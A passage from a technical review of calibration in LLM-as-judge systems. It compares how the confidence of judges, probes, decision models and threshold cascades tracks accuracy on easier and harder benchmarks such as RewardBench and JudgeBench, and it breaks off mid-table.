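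Lichtenstein and colleagues also describe an experiment by the psychologist Stuart Oskamp that resembles the training of J1-Llama-8B. Students used personality-test profiles to decide whether patients had a psychiatric or a medical condition. One group learned rules for making better decisions, and its accuracy rose from 67% to 73%. Its confidence stayed at 78%, so its calibration improved only because it became more accurate. Another group received feedback on its calibration and lowered its confidence from 78% to 74%, with no change in accuracy.

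### The effect in language models

In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) looked for the same effect in 11 models from 2024 and 2025. They registered their plan in advance and used six sets of questions, including science trivia, reading comprehension and logic puzzles. For most sets, the models answered the questions themselves instead of judging other models' answers. Average confidence was 88% and accuracy was 79%, but this 9-point gap depends on how many hard questions the sets contained.

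The science questions (SciQ) were easy for all the models, but the 86 logic puzzles from the US law school admission test were very hard for some of them.

| Model | SciQ: accuracy | SciQ: confidence | Logic: accuracy | Logic: confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 95% | 95% | 38% | 90% |
| GPT-4o | 97% | 92% | 36% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97% | 92% | 45% | 71% |
| o3 | 98% | 83% | 97% | 82% |

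Llama 3.1 70B looked almost perfectly calibrated on SciQ, but on the logic puzzles it was 90% confident and mostly wrong. OpenAI's o3 made the opposite error and was underconfident on SciQ. It was about 83% confident on both SciQ and BoolQ, a set of true-or-false questions. That was close to its 86% accuracy on BoolQ but 15 points below its accuracy on SciQ.

These sets differ in subject as well as difficulty, so Michael and colleagues built another, LifeEval, in which only the difficulty changes. Each question gives a person's sex and an age the person has already reached. The model guesses the age at death and states how likely the guess is to be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables give the actual probability. For the 1-year margin, average confidence was 34.2% and the actual probability was 9.6%. For the 20-year margin, average confidence was 80.5% and the actual probability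 was 92.0%.

The researchers also measured how fast each model's overconfidence grew with difficulty, which is roughly $1-s$ in the formula above. A value of 1 means that confidence doesn't change with difficulty, and 0 means that it adjusts fully to difficulty. Claude Haiku 3 had a value of 0.996, Llama 3.1 70B had 0.87 and GPT-4o had 0.60. The five models the researchers classed as reasoning models averaged 0.17, and DeepSeek-R1 had 0.05.

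Some of these good results may come from memory, because the life tables are public. An automated check found strong signs of specific table values in about 71% of DeepSeek-R1's answers, but almost none in those of Claude Sonnet 3.7, which still had a value of only 0.18. Some models can adjust their confidence when the difficulty is visible in the question.

Models seem to have more trouble noticing difficulty when it is hidden. Claude Sonnet 3.7 was 81% confident on the logic puzzles but got 42% of them right. A narrow margin in LifeEval makes it obvious that a question is hard, but nothing in a logic puzzle warns a model that it has misread a rule. JudgeBench pairs are more like the puzzles, since both answers read equally well and the error may be a single wrong step.

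### Why confidence lags behind difficulty

Michael and colleagues explain the effect mainly as regression to the mean. Harder questions lower accuracy directly, but they lower confidence only as far as the person or model notices the difficulty. Because confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy, it stays closer to its usual level than accuracy does. This can happen without any wish to impress, though the researchers add that training on human feedback may also raise confidence if people prefer assured answers.

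Part of the effect may come from how researchers measure it. Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000) point out in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research* that when confidence is limited to between 0.5 and 1, it cannot be too low at 50% accuracy or too high at 100% accuracy. Random errors in confidence therefore look like overconfidence on hard sets and underconfidence on easy ones. Bad luck on a test also lowers people's accuracy and raises their apparent overconfidence by the same amount.

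Juslin and colleagues corrected some of their own data for these two problems. Before the correction, overconfidence fell by 6.3 points for each 10-point rise in accuracy. After it, overconfidence fell by 2.0 points, which was no longer clearly different from zero.

These problems are too small to explain J1-Llama-8B's results. Its confidence on JudgeBench was 26 points too high, while the standard error of its accuracy over the 620 pairs is only about 2 points. Juslin and colleagues estimate that the limits of the scale alone would make people about 6 points overconfident at 50% accuracy. A judge's confidence would have to be far noisier than a person's for those limits to explain most of the 26-point gap.

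Another of their findings may matter more for JudgeBench. They compared 95 results from tests whose questions experimenters selected with 35 from tests that drew questions at random from a defined group, such as all the world's countries. Average confidence was 73% on both kinds of test, but accuracy was 64% on the selected questions and 72% on the random ones. People's confidence was about right for the random questions but too high for the selected sets, which contained many questions on which their usual clues failed. Even when accuracy was 65% on both kinds of test, overconfidence was 10 points on selected questions and 5 on random ones.

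JudgeBench is a highly selective set because Tan and colleagues kept only questions that GPT-4o answered correctly on some attempts and incorrectly on others. A judge's overconfidence on this set is real, but it does not show how overconfident the same judge would be on a random sample of requests.

### Fourteen judges on JudgeBench

The same pattern appears across judges on a single test set. Tian and colleagues asked 14 models for verdicts and confidences on the 350 JudgeBench pairs written by GPT-4o. Accuracy ranged from 20% for Mistral-Nemo to 77% for Qwen3-235B, and ECE ranged from 0.74 to 0.12.

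If a judge was overconfident throughout, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. By this estimate, 13 of the 14 judges had an average confidence between 0.82 and 0.95, and only Gemini 2.5 Flash was lower, at about 0.70. The least accurate judge, Mistral-Nemo, was also the most confident. Because nearly all the judges were about equally confident, ranking them by ECE gives almost the same order as ranking them by accuracy, and we can learn little from it about which judges' confidence changes with difficulty. The accuracies probably count a judge as correct only if it chooses the right response in both presentation orders, which exaggerates the overconfidence but does not affect the estimates of average confidence.

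Tian and colleagues propose a new measure, the TH-Score, for people who want to keep only a judge's most confident verdicts. It uses the verdicts with a confidence near 1 or near 0, in the main results within 0.1 of either end:

$$\text{TH-Score} = \left(e^{\,\text{accuracy}-0.5}-1\right)\times\text{percentage}$$

Here, accuracy covers only the verdicts in those ranges, and percentage is their share of all verdicts. GPT-4.1 had 38% of its verdicts in those ranges and got 83.5% of them right, so the formula gives 15.1. The paper reports 7.55. Its other scores are also about half of what the formula gives, so the ranking is unchanged.

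The TH-Score rewards a judge for often being highly confident and usually being right, but it still depends on how difficult the test set is. By the formula, a judge that always reports 0.95 confidence scores 41 on a set where it is 84.4% accurate and 5 on one where it is 54.9% accurate. A judge that always reports 0.84 scores zero on both sets, because none of its verdicts count.

The paper's remedy for overconfidence is a "fuser", a language model that reads the verdicts, confidences and explanations of several judges before giving its own. With Qwen3-235B as the fuser, accuracy rose from 77.4% to 86.3% and ECE fell from 0.118 to 0.064. A majority vote reached 80.0% accuracy and an ECE of 0.108. The method did not help GPT-4o, whose accuracy stayed at 49.7% while its ECE got slightly worse, or DeepSeek-R1, which got worse on both measures.

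Most of the improvement in calibration seems to come from higher accuracy, not from more cautious confidence. When GPT-4.1-mini acted as the fuser, its accuracy rose by 27 points and its ECE fell by 0.22, while its estimated average confidence rose from about 0.88 to 0.93. The other judges' explanations made the pairs easier for it, as an easier test set would, so its accuracy moved closer to its high confidence. If so, the fuser would become overconfident again on pairs that all the judges find hard.

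### What would show that a judge recognises hard pairs?

A low ECE on one set is weak evidence that a judge's confidence tracks whether its verdicts are right, since a judge that always states the same confidence can get a low ECE if that confidence is close to its accuracy. Higher confidence for right verdicts than for wrong ones within the same set is better evidence. AUROC measures this, and guessing would score 0.5. On JudgeBench, the AUROC of stated confidence was 0.47 for Llama-8B and 0.54 for J1-Llama-8B. With 620 pairs, the standard error is about 0.02, so neither is clearly different from guessing. J1-Llama-70B reached 0.62 and Qwen-32B reached 0.69, so their confidence does help somewhat in telling right verdicts from wrong ones.

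Confidence should also fall by about as much as accuracy when the questions get harder but stay otherwise similar. The MMLU-Pro and GPQA parts of PPE are again the closest comparison. The eight judges' average accuracy was 10 points lower on GPQA than on MMLU-Pro, but their average confidence, inferred as before, was only about 3.6 points lower. J1-Llama-70B's confidence fell the most, by 7.5 points, while its accuracy fell by 13.8.

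A judge's stated confidence can rank its verdicts well within a set but hardly change on a harder set. Qwen-32B had the highest AUROC of the judges for stated confidence, but its average confidence fell by less than 4 points between MMLU-Pro and GPQA, while its accuracy fell by almost 13.

The cleaner test suggested for accuracy, which splits one subject's questions into easy and hard halves, would also work for confidence if the judge saw the questions in random order. If a judge recognises difficulty, its confidence should fall on the hard half by about as much as its accuracy does. The test could also include pairs of equally good answers, for which the right confidence is close to 0.5. If J1-Llama-8B still gave a confidence of about 0.8 on those pairs, it would clearly be repeating its usual number instead of estimating its chance of being right.

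## Does the best confidence method change with the difficulty of the test?

The best confidence method changed with the test set in an experiment by Radharapu and colleagues, who compared several methods on RewardBench and JudgeBench. A linear probe, which reads a judge's internal activations, had the best calibration on JudgeBench for all eight judges. On RewardBench, at least one simpler method was better calibrated than the probe for seven of the eight. The researchers think this happened because probes give cautious estimates. Their results better fit the explanation that a probe learns how often the judge was right on the probe's training data, and that its confidence on new tests largely reflects that rate.

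### The probe experiment

The probes were trained on Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), a benchmark for reward models that Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) introduced in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. The most direct test of a reward model is to train a language model with it and see how much people like the result. That is too expensive to do every time, so PPE offers two cheaper tests.

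The first part has about 10,200 pairs of answers from 20 language models, in 121 languages, with labels showing which answer a person preferred. The second has about 12,700 pairs from four models, and each pair has one correct and one incorrect answer. Its questions come from MMLU-Pro (academic multiple choice), MATH (competition mathematics), GPQA (very hard science), MBPP-Plus (short programs) and IFEval (instructions that a program can check).

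Radharapu and colleagues trained a separate probe for each judge on 4,000 of its verdicts, 2,000 from each part of PPE. They tested the probes on 620 JudgeBench pairs and about 3,000 RewardBench pairs, none of them from the training data. The simpler methods were the judge's stated confidence and two measures of agreement among ten runs. The table gives the Kuiper statistic (lower is better). It omits self-consistency, whose scores were usually close to those of majority vote.

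| Judge | JudgeBench: stated | JudgeBench: majority | JudgeBench: probe | RewardBench: stated | RewardBench: majority | RewardBench: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 0.205 | 0.076 | 0.072 | 0.032 | 0.035 | 0.120 |
| J1-Llama-8B | 0.274 | 0.271 | 0.122 | 0.009 | 0.076 | 0.166 |
| Llama-70B | 0.152 | 0.238 | 0.062 | 0.035 | 0.040 | 0.065 |
| J1-Llama-70B | 0.156 | 0.200 | 0.075 | 0.067 | 0.031 | 0.128 |
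| Qwen-32B | 0.103 | 0.159 | 0.055 | 0.023 | 0.034 | 0.092 |
| J1-Qwen-32B | 0.114 | 0.076 | 0.037 | 0.041 | 0.232 | 0.111 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.128 | 0.074 | 0.060 | 0.020 | 0.017 | 0.140 |
| Llama Scout | 0.139 | 0.296 | 0.056 | 0.074 | 0.218 | 0.068 |
| Average | 0.159 | 0.174 | 0.067 | 0.038 | 0.085 | 0.111 |

A developer who chose a confidence method using RewardBench would usually pick stated confidence, but on JudgeBench its average error is more than twice the probe's. Llama Scout is the only judge for which the probe does better on RewardBench, and only on the Kuiper statistic. The probe's ECE for this judge is 0.088, against 0.067 for stated confidence. RewardBench is also not easy for Llama Scout, which gets only 62% of the pairs right.

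Some of the probe's wins on JudgeBench are too small to distinguish from chance. For Llama-8B, it leads majority vote by 0.004, but chance alone can produce a difference of about 0.03 on 620 pairs.

The majority-vote results for the Qwen judges are hard to trust. J1-Qwen-32B is right on 94% of RewardBench pairs, but its majority vote has an ECE of 0.249, and the paper describes repeated runs as making the Qwen judges underconfident. If single runs are right 94% of the time, the winning answer must get at least 94% of the votes on average, so underconfidence could not produce an error that large. Perhaps many runs gave no usable verdict, for example by scoring both answers equally. This problem doesn't affect the comparison between the probe and stated confidence, because each needs only one run.

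### The best training loss changes too

A training loss is the penalty a probe learns to minimise. The main experiment used the squared difference between confidence and outcome. For three judges, Radharapu and colleagues also tried cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the probe gave the actual outcome. The table again shows the Kuiper statistic.

| Judge | JudgeBench: squared error | JudgeBench: cross-entropy | RewardBench: squared error | RewardBench: cross-entropy |
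|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-70B | 0.055 | 0.190 | 0.117 | 0.037 |
| Qwen-32B | 0.068 | 0.155 | 0.123 | 0.032 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.099 | 0.160 | 0.143 | 0.036 |

For every judge, probes trained with squared error do better on JudgeBench and probes trained with cross-entropy do better on RewardBench, including when measured by ECE. The cross-entropy probes seem to have been much more confident. For Llama-70B, their ECE implies an average confidence of about 0.86 on JudgeBench, where the judge was right 64% of the time, and between 0.82 and 0.96 on RewardBench, where it was right 89% of the time. The probe was overconfident in much the same way as the judge's stated confidence, and RewardBench's easier questions hid this in both cases.

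Squared error and cross-entropy are both lowest, on average, when the confidence equals the true probability, so it is odd that the choice between them made such a difference. The cross-entropy probes were poorly calibrated even on new PPE pairs. On the pairs with checkable answers, Llama-70B's cross-entropy probe had a Kuiper statistic of 0.136, against 0.032 for its squared-error probe. One possible reason is overfitting, since each probe has thousands of weights and was trained on only 4,000 examples.

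The way the researchers turned the probe's output into a confidence may also matter. Cutting off the raw output at 0 and 1 works for a probe trained with squared error, but a probe trained with cross-entropy normally produces a logit, and a logit of 1 corresponds to a probability of only 0.73. If the researchers cut off both outputs this way, every probability above 0.73 from the cross-entropy probe became complete certainty.

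The same study tested versions of focal loss, which gives more weight to verdicts that the probe gets badly wrong. One version worked well on both sets for Llama-70B, at 0.074 on JudgeBench and 0.035 on RewardBench. On JudgeBench, it did clearly worse than squared error for the other two judges.

A probe's score can also vary between experiments. Llama-70B's squared-error probe scores 0.117 on RewardBench in these results but 0.065 in the main results, and the paper does not explain the difference. For gpt-oss-20b on JudgeBench, the two scores are 0.099 and 0.060. With the higher score, the probe would do worse than majority vote, which scores 0.074, so the claim that probes did best for all eight judges is less certain.

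### Are probes cautious, or do they repeat what they learned?

RewardBench makes stated confidence look better than it is, but that does not explain why the probes did worse there than on JudgeBench. Radharapu and colleagues suggest that probes reduce overconfidence, which leaves them somewhat underconfident on easy sets. They consider this a good tradeoff in medicine, law or finance, where a confident mistake can do serious harm. As evidence, they report that a probe's most confident verdicts are fewer but more accurate than those with the highest stated confidence.

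Just lowering every stated confidence could have the same effect. If we subtracted 0.1 from each one, fewer verdicts would reach 0.9, and those that did would be the ones with the highest original confidence.

Nothing in the training makes a probe cautious either. Squared error penalises a confidence that is 0.1 too low exactly as much as one that is 0.1 too high. What it does do is tie the probe's average confidence to the judge's accuracy on the training data. With $c_j$ and $y_j$ again standing for the confidence and outcome of verdict $j$, the best value of the constant $b$ in the probe's formula satisfies

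$$\frac{\partial}{\partial b}\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(c_j-y_j)^2 = \frac{2}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(c_j-y_j) = 0$$

The average confidence therefore equals the accuracy on the training data, apart from small effects of the cut-offs and of incomplete training. On a new test, the average differs from this level only if the probe can detect from the activations that the pairs are easier or harder. This resembles the regression to the mean that Michael and colleagues describe, except that here the training data determine the usual level.

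The next table compares each judge's accuracy on the three datasets. The PPE column assumes that the five kinds of checkable question made up equal shares of the training data. The last column is the judge's RewardBench accuracy minus the probe's ECE, which equals the probe's average confidence if the probe was underconfident throughout.

| Judge | PPE training mix | JudgeBench | RewardBench | Probe's average confidence on RewardBench (inferred) |
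|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 57% | 55% | 74% | 0.60 |
| J1-Llama-8B | 60% | 55% | 84% | 0.65 |
| Llama-70B | 66% | 64% | 89% | 0.82 |
| J1-Llama-70B | 70% | 67% | 94% | 0.80 |
| Qwen-32B | 72% | 80% | 94% | 0.83 |
| J1-Qwen-32B | 72% | 78% | 94% | 0.82 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 69% | 80% | 92% | 0.73 |
| Llama Scout | 54% | 58% | 62% | 0.53 |
| Average | 65% | 67% | 86% | 0.72 |

On average, the judges were almost exactly as accurate on JudgeBench as on the training data, and 21 points more accurate on RewardBench. A probe that always gave the judge's accuracy on the training data as its confidence would look well calibrated on JudgeBench and underconfident on RewardBench, even if it could not tell difficult pairs from easy ones.

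On RewardBench, four of the probes had confidence within about 5 points of their training accuracy. The other four probes' confidence rose by 10 to 17 points, which was still too little to match their accuracy there. On average, the probes' confidence moved about 36% of the way from their training accuracy to their RewardBench accuracy.

We can also compare the probes with a method that ignores the pair and always gives the judge's training accuracy as its confidence. On JudgeBench, this method's ECE would average 0.049, against 0.089 for the probes, and it would beat the probe for six of the eight judges. Some of that gap is due to chance, which adds roughly 0.03 to the ECE when confidences are spread over several groups. Still, a low ECE on JudgeBench proves little, since a method can achieve one while ignoring the pair. On RewardBench, the same method would have an average ECE of 0.206,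 against 0.132 for the probes, so the probes did pick up some sign that those pairs were easier.

J1-Llama-8B is the clearest case against caution. Its probe has an ECE of 0.135 on JudgeBench, the hard set, where the judge was right 54.9% of the time. If the probe was mostly overconfident there, its average confidence was about 0.68, or about 13 points too high. Its average confidence was nearly the same on the easy set, where it was about 19 points too low.

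### An easy set that the probes had seen

If easiness alone makes probes underconfident, they should be underconfident on every easy set. PPE's maths pairs test this, because they are at least as easy as RewardBench for the Qwen judges and gpt-oss-20b, and the probes were trained on other pairs of the same kind.

| Judge | Maths: accuracy | Maths: ECE, stated | Maths: ECE, probe | RewardBench: accuracy | RewardBench: ECE, stated | RewardBench: ECE, probe |
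|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B | 95.6% | 0.036 | 0.032 | 93.8% | 0.027 | 0.106 |
| J1-Qwen-32B | 95.2% | 0.038 | 0.035 | 94.3% | 0.043 | 0.128 |
| J1-Llama-70B | 86.9% | 0.034 | 0.034 | 94.4% | 0.078 | 0.140 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 95.3% | 0.012 | 0.079 | 92.3% | 0.019 | 0.192 |

For Qwen-32B, the probe and stated confidence are practically tied on maths, both with a Kuiper statistic of 0.034. The probe's average confidence on maths must have been at least 0.92, against about 0.83 on RewardBench, where the judge was almost as accurate. This probe can evidently give high confidence on easy pairs when it has been trained on similar ones.

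A probe therefore seems to learn roughly how often the judge is right on each familiar kind of question, not just the judge's overall accuracy, and to fall back towards the average on unfamiliar pairs. Its confidence estimates look cautious on RewardBench only because the training data were harder.

The gpt-oss-20b probe fits less neatly. It did worse than stated confidence on maths too, where its average confidence was probably about 0.87, or 8 points too low. It did distinguish between familiar subjects, since its average was at most 0.58 on the code pairs, where the judge was right only 53% of the time. This probe may really be somewhat cautious, or the activations it reads, from the judge's eighth layer, may contain less information about whether the verdict is right. A squared-error fit pulls its predictions towards the average when its inputs are not very informative, which would make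 the confidence too low on easy pairs and too high on hard ones.

### Do probes find more of the wrong verdicts?

Calibration on JudgeBench depends heavily on getting the overall level of confidence right, while AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences. Radharapu and colleagues report AUROC for seven of the judges on JudgeBench. The probe's AUROC ranges from 0.52 for Llama-8B to 0.71 for Qwen-32B and averages 0.62, compared with 0.60 for stated confidence.

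The probe had the highest AUROC of eleven methods for five of the seven judges, but it never led by more than 2 points, which is about one standard error. For Llama-8B, the probe scored 0.52, below the 0.55 for semantic entropy, which measures how much repeated answers differ in meaning.

For gpt-oss-20b, six methods beat the probe's 0.62. The best was "energy", which reached 0.72 and is calculated from the judge's raw scores for possible next tokens. This suggests the judge's internal numbers contained useful information that the probe missed. But energy was no better than guessing for J1-Llama-70B and J1-Qwen-32B, so the best method can depend on the judge even on the same test.

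The probe's average Kuiper statistic on JudgeBench was less than half that of stated confidence, although the probe was hardly better at telling right verdicts from wrong ones. Most of its advantage must have come from a more suitable level of confidence. A simple correction might have given stated confidence the same advantage, but the comparison did not include one, because the other methods had no labelled verdicts to learn from, while the probe had 4,000.

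### What happens when every method gets the same labels?

For each benchmark, Agnihotri and Kapoor gave every method the same 100 labelled items from that benchmark. They compared a "decision model", which outputs a probability for each option instead of writing text, with the ordinary token probabilities of the language model it was built from and with Skywork's 8-billion-parameter reward model. The decision model is a product of their own company, FuturixAI. Each result is an average over 20 random splits of the data. The Brier scores for pairs seem to be double the usual ones, so they can be compared only within a row.

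| Benchmark | Brier: decision model | Brier: token probabilities | Brier: reward model | ECE: decision model | ECE: token probabilities | ECE: reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE, single answers | 0.184 | 0.222 | 0.217 | 0.058 | 0.059 | 0.073 |
| JudgeBench | 0.297 | 0.373 | 0.352 | 0.066 | 0.067 | 0.063 |
| RM-Bench | 0.160 | 0.219 | 0.079 | 0.030 | 0.036 | 0.022 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.214 | 0.215 | 0.153 | 0.041 | 0.033 | 0.030 |

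At first sight, the best confidence method also changes with difficulty. The decision model has the best Brier score on the two harder tests, where the three systems were right 66% to 78% of the time. The reward model has the best score on the two easier tests, where they were right 85% to 95%.

On all four benchmarks, the systems rank in the same order by Brier score as by accuracy. According to the paper, the reward model had trained on preference pairs like those in RM-Bench and RewardBench 2. The winner changes mainly because different systems judge different tasks well, so the change is weak evidence about which confidence method is best.

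The three methods differ in ECE by at most 0.015, far less than the gaps between methods in the probe experiment. A hundred labels from the test itself seem to remove most of the difference in calibration between them.

The study also includes a control that resembles the probe experiment, a new output layer trained on the original language model's activations with labels from each benchmark. Its Brier score was 0.186 on RM-Bench, against 0.219 for token probabilities, and 0.191 on RewardBench 2, against 0.215. So a probe need not do worse than token probabilities on easier tests if it is trained on labels from those tests. This evidence is modest, because the control had at least 400 labels instead of the 100 in the probe experiment, and the Brier score also rewards accuracy.

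### The same judge on harder problems

The second half of the study is a better test of caution. Agnihotri and Kapoor trained a small language model on mathematics, using the decision model's confidence as the reward. They had corrected that confidence once, with 1,024 PPE maths answers, 36% of which were right, and did not update the correction afterwards.

The small model solved more than two-thirds of the full set of training problems at least half of the time, and the decision model's average confidence was 4 to 6 points too low. The authors then trained on only the 1,758 problems that the small model mostly failed. Only 17% of its answers were right, but the average confidence was 28%, about 11 points too high.

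The judge was too unsure on the easier answers and too sure on the harder ones, as we would expect if its confidence still partly reflected its accuracy on the data used to correct it. A generally cautious judge would have been too unsure on both. From that data to the hard problems, accuracy fell by 19 points and average confidence by about 8, so confidence fell 42% as much as accuracy. That is close to the 36% for the probes on RewardBench, though the two experiments are so different that the match could be luck.

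The decision model could still tell right answers from wrong ones on the hard problems, with an AUROC of 0.89, but its overall level of confidence was badly off. The authors suggest correcting this with about 100 labelled answers to hard problems, though they had not yet tested it. They did test the approach on code, where the correction learned on maths left an ECE of 0.142 and using 100 labelled code answers reduced it to 0.090.

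The correction lowered the decision model's ECE in each of the other four subjects in PPE. But the equivalent correction for token probabilities raised their ECE in all four, including from 0.199 to 0.300 on questions about following instructions.

### Weaker evidence from other studies

Few other studies test whether the best method changes with difficulty. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) combined the verdicts of many judges on JudgeBench, RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and another test. It reports that a correction learned on hard items works well on easy ones, but that one learned on easy items works less well on hard ones. The results look wrong, because the paper also reports that on JudgeBench, correcting a single number, the share of judges voting for an answer, raised the accuracy of the majority vote from 70.4% to 100%.

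No such correction could do this if the labels were properly mixed, because two pairs with the same share of votes get the same corrected probability, even if the majority is right on one and wrong on the other. Most likely, the right answer nearly always had the same code in the data, so the correction learned to give that code every time.

*Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) is sounder but doesn't test the reversal. The team trained two small judges to predict what share of raters would prefer each answer, using votes from Gemini 2.5 Flash in place of human votes. They measured calibration on only one collection of pairs and reported only accuracy for JudgeBench.

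Their results show that the best method can change with the judge. For Gemma-2-9B, temperature scaling had the lowest ECE, at 0.083, slightly below the best specially trained version at 0.088. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the trained version had a much lower ECE than temperature scaling, at 0.102 against 0.153. Temperature scaling alone lowered the ECE of Gemma's token probabilities by about a third. The labels used to fit it came from the same kind of data as the test, so this agrees with the finding that a few suitable labels can repair much of a judge's calibration.

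The ranking of confidence methods can also change in tests without a judge. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) studied models that answer questions themselves. One version of its method was well calibrated on data like those used to set it up, but did worse than uncorrected token probabilities on a different set of maths problems.

### What experiment would settle it?

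Someone could train two probes for the same judge, one on easy pairs and one on hard pairs, and test both on easy and hard sets. PPE would be suitable if the researchers chose easy and hard pairs within each subject, so that the probes' training data differed only in difficulty.

The two explanations lead to different predictions. If probes tend to give low confidence whatever they were trained on, both should be underconfident on RewardBench, and neither should be overconfident on JudgeBench. If their confidence reflects the judge's accuracy on their training pairs, the probe trained on easy pairs should be overconfident on JudgeBench. Suppose the judge was right on 90% of that probe's training pairs and 67% of the JudgeBench pairs. If the probe's average confidence again moved 36% of the way from the training accuracy to the test accuracy, it would be about 82% on JudgeBench, or 15 points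 too high.

The experiment should also correct stated confidence using the same labels as the probe, and include a baseline that always reports the training accuracy as its confidence. If neither could match the probe, the probe's advantage would have to come from information in the activations. This matters for the high-stakes uses that Radharapu and colleagues have in mind. If a probe mostly repeats its training accuracy, a hospital that trained it on routine cases could not rely on it to report lower confidence on difficult ones.

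## Can a confidence threshold set on one benchmark be trusted on another?

A confidence threshold that works on one benchmark can let through several times as many errors on a harder one, so developers need to check it on examples from their own work. A cascade accepts a cheap judge's verdict if the judge's confidence reaches the threshold, and otherwise sends the case to a stronger judge or a person. Radharapu and colleagues expect this routing to cut costs sharply if the cheap judge's confidence matches its accuracy.

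### How one threshold can give 16% error or 45%

Suppose a judge is as accurate as J1-Llama-8B and states a confidence of 0.82 on every pair. J1-Llama-8B's own stated confidence also hardly changes between RewardBench and JudgeBench. A developer who can tolerate 20% errors tries a threshold of 0.8 on RewardBench. All the judge's verdicts pass, and 84.4% of them are right, so about 16% are wrong.

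On JudgeBench, all of the judge's verdicts still pass the threshold, but only 54.9% of them are correct. Changing the threshold would not fix this, because every verdict passes at any threshold up to 0.82 and none passes at a higher one.

### A threshold frozen in advance

In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested a cascade whose first judge, JEV, does become less confident on harder pairs. JEV is a commercial service that returns a probability for each possible verdict and writes no text. Its confidence is the largest of these probabilities, and its expected calibration error (ECE) was about 0.01 on RewardBench and 0.03 on JudgeBench.

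The team compared JEV with sixteen other judges, two of them reward models. JEV and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both scored 92.5% on 1,500 RewardBench pairs, but on JudgeBench JEV scored 78.6% and GPT-6 Astra scored 93.1%. JEV cost about $0.04 per 1,000 judgments, and GPT-6 Astra cost about $12.

In the cascade, JEV judged each pair in both orders, and the team averaged the probabilities. They used 96 labelled pairs to find the lowest threshold at which the cascade scored no more than two points below GPT-6. They then applied that threshold, 0.9, unchanged to 1,610 other pairs.

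| Held-out pairs | JEV alone | Cascade | GPT-6 alone | Sent to GPT-6 | Cost relative to GPT-6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench (1,340) | 92.8% | 93.7% | 92.4% | 25% | 27% |
| JudgeBench (270) | 81.3% | 92.2% | 93.0% | 65% | 67% |
| All (1,610) | 90.9% | 93.4% | 92.5% | 32% | 41% |

The cascade beat GPT-6 by 0.9 points at 41% of its cost, but this result depends heavily on the mix of pairs, 83% of which came from RewardBench. An earlier version of the study used 510 of the same pairs, 53% of them from JudgeBench. With the same threshold and verdicts, the cascade scored 0.6 points below GPT-6 at 57% of its cost.

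A cascade can beat its stronger judge if the two judges make different mistakes and the weaker one has low confidence in its wrong answers. Doubtful labels may also explain part of the lead on RewardBench. Human reviewers who could not see the labels checked 29 RewardBench pairs on which only one of the two judges matched the label. JEV matched the label on 12 of these pairs, but the reviewers agreed with JEV on only 5.

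JEV was confident less often on JudgeBench, the harder benchmark, but its confident verdicts there were still wrong more often. Its confidence reached 0.9 on 75% of all RewardBench pairs and 35% of all JudgeBench pairs. Of those verdicts, 1.8% were wrong on RewardBench and 5.7% on JudgeBench.

### Other thresholds failed on JudgeBench

Li and colleagues applied the same selection rule to other combinations of judges. The last two columns show how much more or less accurate each cascade was than its stronger judge.

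| First judge | Stronger judge | Threshold | RewardBench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JEV | GPT-6 | 0.9 | +1.3 points | −0.7 points |
| JEV | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.7 | +0.8 | −4.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | GPT-6 | 0.7 | +1.2 | −7.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-6 | 0.6 | +0.5 | −4.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 8B | GPT-6 | Score difference of 4 | +2.8 | −6.7 |

All five cascades look safe on RewardBench, but four of them lose more than four points on JudgeBench. Only 32 of the 96 pairs used to choose the thresholds came from JudgeBench, so gains on the easier pairs could hide losses on the harder ones.

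The threshold needed for a given result also varied widely between the two benchmarks. JEV scored within half a point of GPT-6 on RewardBench without sending it any pairs, but matching that margin on JudgeBench required a threshold of 0.99, which sent 90% of the pairs to GPT-6.

### Where confidence stops finding errors

A threshold can help only if right verdicts tend to have higher confidence than wrong ones. The table shows JEV's AUROC, which measures this, on several kinds of task. HaluEval is a collection of model answers and summaries labeled for made-up information.

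| Task | JEV's accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 92.5% | 0.88 |
| HaluEval answers, with evidence supplied | 87.3% | 0.83 |
| RM-Bench, right answer more elaborate | 89.4% | 0.87 |
| RM-Bench, same style | 85.4% | 0.83 |
| RM-Bench, wrong answer more elaborate | 76.6% | 0.75 |
| JudgeBench | 78.6% | 0.75 |
| RewardBench 2, four answers | 73.0% | 0.79 |
| HaluEval summaries, with the source supplied | 69.8% | 0.69 |
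| HaluEval general responses, with no reference | 53.5% | 0.50 |

On RM-Bench pairs where the wrong answer was more elaborate, a threshold of 0.9 left the cascade one point below GPT-6. A threshold of 0.99 closed the gap but sent 76% of the pairs to GPT-6.

The cascade has no good threshold for the general responses because JEV was no more confident when it was right than when it was wrong. Its confidence averaged 0.91, although it was right only about half the time. A stronger judge might not have helped, since GPT-5.4 scored only 56% and was even more confident. The sample had only 200 responses, but such a large gap between confidence and accuracy is unlikely to be chance.

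### Why good calibration did not save CLM

Nandakishore tested a cascade that began with CLM, the open model that scored near chance on several benchmarks. CLM's average confidence was 24 to 40 percentage points above its accuracy. A single temperature, fitted on separate items pooled from all the benchmarks, removed most of this overconfidence.

The cascade then passed CLM's less confident verdicts to Qwen3-32B. For each benchmark, Nandakishore chose the lowest threshold that kept at least 97% of Qwen3-32B's accuracy on the separate items. The last column shows the accuracy when the same share of items, chosen at random, goes to Qwen3-32B.

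| Benchmark | ECE before | ECE after | Sent to Qwen3-32B | Cascade accuracy | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
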